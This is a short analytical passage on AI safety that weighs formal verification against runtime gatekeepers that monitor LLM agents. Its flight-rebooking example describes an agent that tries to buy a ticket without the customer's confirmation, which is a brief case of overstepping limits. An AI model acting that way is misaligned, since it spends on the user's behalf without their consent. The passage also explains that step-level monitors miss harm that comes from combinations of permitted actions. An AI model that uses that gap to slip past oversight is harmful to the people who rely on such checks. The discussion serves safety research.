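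*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but argues that it is no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. According to the talk, developers who used only verified programs instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. This is a serious problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal never to run a system without a proof, but a much smaller one for verified infrastructure, which developers can use with the models they would have run anyway.

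A gatekeeper for an AI agent lies between these two approaches, because it checks what the model does but not how it decides. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls this kind of monitoring the most mature part of its field and the only one with demonstrated use in production. However, its guarantees cover only a single step or a short sequence of steps, and harm can come from a combination of steps. For example, an agent moving a customer to a different flight might cancel the old booking, which the rules allow, and then try to buy a new ticket without the customer's confirmation. The gatekeeper correctly blocks the purchase, but this leaves the customer without a flight, even though every action that went through was permitted.

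One study in the review tested agents that carry out transactions and found that blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to tasks that ended safely. A gatekeeper could instead check the whole plan before the first step, but it would then need a world model that predicts how airlines and customers respond.
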